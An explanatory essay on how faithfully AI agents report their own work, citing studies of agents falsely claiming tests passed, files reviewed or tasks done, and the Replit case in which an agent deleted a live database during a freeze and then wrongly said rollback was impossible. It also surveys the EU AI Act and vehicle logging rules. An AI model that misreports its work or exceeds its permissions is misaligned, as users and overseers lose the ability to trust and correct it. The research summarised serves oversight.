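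Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median report resembled the plan and the log equally. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Some of this correlation may come from the method, because both measures use the same log. If the software sorted a log badly, that log would look unlike both the plan and the report. If the pattern is real, it would mislead the manager most when the agent had planned to refer a refund to her but then paid it.

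In one part of the study, a model judged whether the log supported each claim and rejected 35.3 per cent of the claims. The researchers drew no conclusions from these verdicts because they agreed with the model on only 56 per cent of the 99 claims they judged by hand. The model had accepted 67 per cent of those 99 claims, while the researchers accepted 36 per cent. Some of the claims the researchers rejected were plainly wrong. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, and another reported pushing its changes when its log contained no such command.

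### How often reports contain false claims

For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took one agent report from each of several hundred randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions. One researcher compared 435 of these reports by hand with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. Of the 435, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or that went beyond what they could support. Fifty-seven reports contained three or more unfaithful claims. The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful just because it was untested.

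Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of errors agents make in a different set of 339 claims, which agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Because models often concede when challenged, a withdrawal is weak evidence of an error, so the researchers also checked these claims against the records and set aside 56 others that they could not settle. Of the 339, 69.3 per cent overstated how far the work had succeeded. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had done all of this, but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the change was not where the user wanted it. Other claims misdescribed the outcome of a check, credited work to the wrong file or version, or presented a guess about a cause as established. Errors that no user noticed may follow a different pattern.

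Users spent an average of 4.3 further messages dealing with a disputed claim. An undisputed error could do more harm, because a later session may rely on the report. Yang and colleagues point out that whoever continues the work will read the report and not retrace the actions behind it. The note about broken goods could mislead Friday's session in the same way.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, covering 20,574 sessions between September 2024 and April 2026. It used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58 per cent of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too soon. This figure is a share of objections rather than of all sessions or reports, and it excludes every false report that the developer believed.

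Tang and colleagues found that episodes became rarer over time, while inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. When the researchers analysed code-editor and command-line terminal sessions separately, the increase in that share was not statistically significant in either group. Terminal sessions had more misreporting to begin with and became more common over the period, which could account for some of the increase.

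These studies also share much of their data. Two of them used only SWE-chat, and SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions. Yang and colleagues used Tang and colleagues' labels as a starting point to find the withdrawn claims in their study. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) used failures that users described online, and found that agents had misstated their own actions in 679 cases, or 10.3 per cent. People are more likely to post about failures that annoyed them, so this figure is no better an estimate of how often agents misreport. False reports are clearly common among coding agents, but the true rate could be well above or below Yang and colleagues' figure.

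### False claims with the evidence in view

Some of these errors are excusable. For example, an agent may report that it has fixed an app because it cannot see the app crash on the developer's computer. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that largely removes this excuse. Agents had to review a collection of files and report how they had done it. Each agent's context included the tool calls that opened the files, so the agent could work out which files it had skipped.

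The five tasks included auditing a billing service for security flaws and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. Eight commercial models ran in the tools their makers sell, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Every collection of files fit within the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent received at least one line that appeared in no other file in the collection.

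By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs. They gave a misleading report in 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, explicitly claiming a complete review in 52.8 per cent and not mentioning the unread files in 27.5 per cent. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could measure what a user who trusted the report would miss.

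| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| It falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| It did not mention the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| It admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete. The comparison is rough because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to find.

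An agent that can read its log may therefore still give a false account of it. One possible reason is that a log lists what an agent did, not what it failed to do. To notice a skipped file, the agent has to compare the files it opened with the files it should have opened. Ordinary software can make that comparison without error, so an operator could have the harness attach a list of unread files to every review. The shop's log has a similar gap. The agent never obtained the manager's approval, so the log has no entry for it, and an agent that reads the log on Friday has to notice that the approval is missing.

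Agents can also delegate parts of a task to subagents, other agents that work on their own and send back results. The main agent then depends on what the subagents report. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate, more runs covered every file. But in the runs that still missed files, 83 to 100 per cent of each model's reports were misleading.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and scattered the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. A model also judged what each report claimed. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to how often this happens in everyday work, but they show that the best commercial agents of mid-2026 could misreport a record they had access to.

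### Reports outside coding

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping, payment and other everyday apps. Each task put some pressure on the agent, such as a notice that claimed authority over it or a limit on how often it could query a service. In one email task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every message the user wanted gone. Another agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend. When it could not read the label, it wrote a text file, sent that instead, and reported that it had sent the printable label. This agent received a higher score for completing the task than one that admitted the problem.

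Gemini 3.8 Flash, acting as judge, found misleading reports in 24.84 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and in none of Claude Opus 5's. Yet in OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. A shop that chose an agent for its good record on one kind of work could still get false reports on another. The rates may also change quickly as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, misled the user in 14.98 per cent of runs, compared with 1.73 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The judge was also one of the nine models tested, and the researchers chose the pressures placed on the agents, so none of these figures estimates how often agents mislead customers in ordinary use.

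Admissions of failure may be more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents that build other agents, and compared their final reports with the logs and the feedback the agents had received. These records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the manager should worry more about an agent that reports no problems than about one that reports several.

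### The Replit database deletion

An agent's admission can still contain important errors. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin seems to have suspected the loss when he returned to the project. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he wondered whether Replit had deleted the database since his last session.

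When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and ignoring his instruction to wait for approval. It said it had panicked when database queries came back empty, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him he could not restore the data, because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback function, and it restored the data.

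Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, so that part of the agent's confession was true. The claim about the rollback was false, and the agent could have avoided it by checking the company's documentation. The Stack quotes its statement that a rollback also reverses database changes. The claim about panic is the hardest to check. A log could show that the queries returned nothing just before the agent deleted the data, but not that the empty results caused the deletion, let alone that the agent panicked.

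The wording of Lemkin's question also makes the confession less informative. According to Tom's Hardware, he began it by stating that the agent had deleted the entire database without permission. A model may well agree with such a statement whether or not it is true. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion.

The documentation lists the agent's conversation context among the things that a rollback restores. Going by that description, a user who undid the deletion would also remove it from the agent's context, and the agent could then have no record of what it had confessed to. Anyone who wants to question an agent about damage should therefore save the session before repairing the damage.

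Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's statements, not from the agent's log. NDTV reports that Masad promised a refund and an investigation "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit did not treat the agent's detailed confession as settling the matter. The company also began separating development databases from live ones, a fix that would work even if the agent's whole account of its motives was wrong.

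### Checking a report, or building it from the log

Software can check an agent's report before anyone relies on it. Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to identify the claims in a report, compare them with the preceding records and give a verdict with supporting excerpts. They tested it on 2,356 claims from their own sample. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When the same model was given the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

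These results are much better than those of the lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, which used an older and smaller model. But they may overstate FaithDetector's accuracy, because the same team defined the types of error, labelled the claims and built the checker. FaithDetector can also be too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file, as that command normally does, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked that the file existed.

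Another approach is to build the explanation from the log in the first place. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, describe a method with four main steps:

1. A model breaks the user's goal into separate requirements.
2. At each point in the log, it notes whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and what evidence the agent had for that.
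3. Ordinary software discards any note that does not point to a suitable entry in the log, and labels mismatches between what the agent did and what it had evidence for.
4. A model turns the resulting table into prose, using nothing else.

The researchers tested the method on agents that answer questions by searching the web, reading documents and running calculations. They compared its tables with ones a person had made from the same logs using the same categories. The method's tables matched 82 per cent of the entries on average, against 6 per cent when a model filled in the whole table at once. The marking was strict, since one mistake made a whole entry wrong. Readers also judged the finished explanations against the logs. They rejected none of the 32 from the full method as unfaithful, but 46 per cent of those that a model wrote directly from the raw log.

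That last figure is the closest any of these studies comes to the manager's question on Friday. The others examine reports from agents that had just done the work. Here, a model in a fresh session read the log afterwards and explained it. For two of the three types of agent, this was the same model that had acted. The test used only 12 questions and one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger model might do far better. A fresh session could be more accurate than the one that did the work, because it is not finishing a task and may be less likely to claim success. But it has less information about what happened, and a question about an old payment may suggest that something went wrong. Nobody has yet measured which of these effects is larger.

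Vineis and colleagues' method would probably list the manager's approval as a requirement for the refund. It would flag that the agent paid as though it had that approval, with nothing in the log to support this. The manager can check this result line by line, which makes it more useful than a fluent apology. But the method could not reveal a customer's false claim of approval unless the shop had saved the customer's message, and even then it might count the lie as evidence of approval.

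## Laws that require AI systems to keep records

The manager can check her agent's account of the refund against a log only because the shop chose to keep one. The European Union will soon make logs compulsory for some AI systems. The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties, including automatic record-keeping, on systems it classes as high-risk. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The amendment postponed the logging duties without changing what they require, judging by the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

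### Which systems need a log

The start date depends on why the Act classes a system as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and border control, and the duties for these systems begin on 2 December 2027. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The Act covers some AI systems that are part of these products, and the duties for those systems begin on 2 August 2028. The delay is 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act.

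An agent that only handles refunds is probably on neither list, so the AI Act would let the shop run it without a log. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay by instalments, the agent would be judging creditworthiness, which is an Annex III use. The Act would normally treat the company that developed the agent as the provider and the shop as the deployer, but under Article 25 a deployer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider. The shop would then have to make sure the agent could keep a proper log. The original provider would have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

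The Act also exempts military systems, and research and testing before a system's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Because of the testing exemption, an agent may do damage before any duty to log its actions applies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, mentions agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems.

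The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's reach over machinery, which it moved to the part of Annex I that leaves AI mainly to each sector's laws (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). The Act's logging articles are not among the few that still apply to those products.

### Who builds, keeps and reads the log

| Duty | Who must carry it out | Who uses the result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
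| Build in automatic logging (Articles 12 and 16) | Provider | Provider and deployer | To detect risks and major changes, and to monitor the system in use |
| Keep the logs (Article 19) | Provider, if it controls them | Provider, and authorities on request | To monitor the system and show that it complies |
| Keep the logs (Article 26) | Deployer, if it controls them | Mainly the deployer | To monitor how the system is working |
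| Explain a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | The person affected | To learn what part the system played and the main elements of the decision |

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. It leaves fairly open which events to record, as long as they serve the purposes in the table. These purposes come from product safety, where the aim is to notice when a system is failing. A log of tool calls might well be enough for that, even if it omits the customer's message and the full prompt, both of which a verbatim replay would need.

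The Act's most detailed logging requirements cover remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched and what input led to a match. It must also identify the people who verified the result, so an investigator can see whom to question. Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

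Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws can change that minimum, especially data protection law, which may require personal details to be deleted sooner. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Someone investigating an incident years later may therefore find detailed documentation of the system's design but no record of what the system did.

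An authority can require a provider to give it access to logs under the provider's control by giving reasons for its request, but these articles give no such right to the person affected. If a bank uses an Annex III system to refuse her a loan and she considers that the refusal harms her fundamental rights, Article 86 gives her the right to obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

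### Whether the system has to explain itself

None of these articles requires an AI system to consult its own log or explain itself. Article 12 is worded as though the duty fell on the system, but Article 16 makes the provider responsible for it. Article 13 comes closest to requiring self-explanation, because the provider's instructions must describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. A provider that has built such a feature must describe it, but Article 13 doesn't require anyone to build one.

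Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret and override its output, and to stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An agent's explanation of its own decision is also output, so overseers have the same reason to be wary of it.

Article 15 has some bearing on an agent's memory. It requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Notes that pass from one session to the next can create this kind of loop, for example when a summary records a breach of the refund limit as permission to exceed it. The article doesn't make clear whether an agent counts as learning when its notes change but its weights don't. Either way, the article is meant to limit errors caused by old outputs, not to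 help a system account for its past.

An audit log, which the agent never reads, would therefore satisfy the logging duties. The Act also does not stop a bank from loading the log into a new session and having the agent draft the explanation that Article 86 requires. The bank would still owe the customer that explanation, and it could not excuse a false one by saying the agent wrote it.

How accurate the explanation must be will depend partly on how courts interpret "main elements of the decision". They could accept the factors that appear in the file, or require the factors that actually produced the result. A 2025 ruling on data protection law supports the stricter reading. In that case, which concerned the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that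 people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. This is close to the second of the four tests, that the reasons given are those acted on. If courts interpret Article 86 in the same way, a merely plausible account that an agent composes from its notes will not be enough.

### Cars that record who was driving

Road vehicles also have their own sector's laws, and some already carry a recorder designed for use in disputes about responsibility. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car on certain motorways while the person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. Each of these cars must have a data storage system for automated driving, which records the date and time when the lane keeping system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or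 detects a collision. It also records the reason for certain events, such as whether the driver overrode the lane keeping system by steering or by braking. Manufacturers must protect this data against manipulation.

Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires cars with a highly or fully automated driving function to store their position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system. They must also record this data when the system asks the driver to take over and when a technical fault occurs.

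Suppose such a car hits the vehicle in front at 10:15:30. If the record shows that the system asked the driver to take over at 10:15:10, investigators will want to know what the driver did in those 20 seconds. If there was no request, they are more likely to question the manufacturer. The record will not make the car's software a party to the case. German law counts the person who switches on the automated function as the driver even while the software is steering, and it makes the vehicle's keeper liable for the damage regardless of fault.

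This record answers a narrow question, and it is useful because software can answer that question without interpreting anyone's motives. It can't explain why the system failed to brake, just as an action log can't explain why the agent ignored the refund limit. A shop could do the same by having its payment system record which person, if any, approved each refund. Monday's entry would show that nobody had. If the agent later read its notes and wrongly named a supervisor as the approver, that entry would clear her. For this to work, the entry would have to come from an approval button that only staff can use.

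The German rules also help people who have been harmed more than the AI Act's logging articles do. If other people need the data for legal claims arising from an accident, the vehicle's keeper must arrange for them to receive it. The law normally requires deletion after six months, but after three years if the vehicle was in an accident. The AI Act's logging articles don't extend the minimum retention period after something goes wrong, and they don't give the injured party access to the logs.

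### Recent official recommendations on agents

The Australian Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. According to Neely's (2026) summary in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Recommendation 22 is that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible. The report makes more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*).

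Neely, who advises businesses, concludes that the agent is "never the party in the dock", so companies need good records of their own. He argues that in a dispute, the agent's explanation counts for very little compared with proof of who authorised the transaction and within what limits. He describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could process refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, but a control outside the model blocked a $40 one, and a record of such a block is hard to dispute. Neely would not demand such records for an agent that books meetings, but thinks a business needs them once an agent spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises customers.

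His practical advice is sound. Recommendation 22, as he summarises it, requires that a human or company always be within the law's reach. A law could do this and also treat the agent as answerable, so the recommendation doesn't settle whether an agent can be answerable as well.

Australia's government is also considering rules for AI developers. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* followed an incident in which an OpenAI system affected Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026), the system accessed public and nonpublic Medicare files. The review's 18 recommendations include duties to report misaligned AI behaviour and possible changes to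 criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. A duty to report would help outsiders more than a duty to log, because they would learn that there was something to investigate.

In Britain, the argument is mainly about which company should answer for harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes agents as software that "can make decisions", but places responsibility for harm on those best able to prevent it. The committee of MPs and peers found that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations would give both developers and deployers duties of due diligence. The Business, Innovation,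 Science and Trade Committee's November report lists liability and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British rules. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

These criticisms apply to the refund case, where the shop is the easiest party to find but can't inspect or retrain the model. If the same model ignores spending limits at hundreds of shops, each may have a log of one odd payment, and only the provider can see the pattern. Rules that hold only the deployer responsible would then make each shop answer for its own payment without correcting the fault in the model.

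### Logs in the hands of the party under suspicion

The AI Act leaves the logs with the companies that have the most to lose from them. If the bank's system refused loans unfairly, the evidence may sit on the bank's own servers or its provider's. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour, but the bank is not an outsider. The articles on logging and retention don't require tamper-evident logs, such as hash chains, or a copy held by an independent party. A separate hosting company that controls the logs might fall outside the retention duties, because those apply only to providers and deployers. After a serious incident, Article 73 bars the provider from altering the system in a way that could hinder a later inquiry into the causes until it has told the authorities. A wrong refund would not count as a serious incident, which means death,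 serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights rules.

Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so a customer could ask about a refused loan eight months later, when the bank may already have lawfully deleted the log. The bank would still owe her an answer, and the easiest way to produce one may be to ask a new session of the system what it would probably have considered. She would have no record to check that answer against.

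As a partial remedy, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a company had breached its duty of care if it refused. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with agents, some of them during testing, have renewed calls for liability rules. New EU rules on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and similarly let courts presume that it was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. But they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank.

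Courts can sometimes decide a case without a log, as the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* did using a screenshot. A borrower who is refused a loan has weaker evidence, because the refusal letter proves only that the bank turned them down.

### Legal duties and moral answerability

All these laws and proposals put the duties on people and organisations, but this doesn't show that an AI agent can't be morally answerable. Lawmakers often assign liability for practical reasons. German law makes a car's keeper pay for an accident even if she lent the car to a careful friend and did nothing wrong, because she is easy to identify and must carry insurance. Her liability doesn't mean that the crash was morally her fault, or that her friend has nothing to explain.

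American law likewise made the Bank of New England responsible for reporting large withdrawals, although its tellers were people who could answer for their own actions. Even if AI agents were full moral agents, legislators would still have good reasons to put the logging duties on companies, which have addresses, assets and staff. The AI Act would read much the same whether or not agents were full moral agents, so the fact that it doesn't mention them being answerable is poor evidence about their moral status.

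For humans, however, a new legal duty can change who owes the customer a moral answer as well as who owes her money. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who accepts that job takes on an obligation to guard against certain harms. On Kiener's account, a person who has that obligation and causally contributes to such a harm is morally answerable for it, even if they were not at fault.

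A law can't make an AI agent answerable just by naming it. Suppose a shop's agent issues a refund on Monday, and the law requires every agent to explain its payments on demand. If the shop asked on Friday, in a new session, the agent would comply by producing an explanation. Whether it gave the actual reasons for the refund, and whether Friday's session had any part in that decision, would still depend on how the agent works and what the shop had saved.
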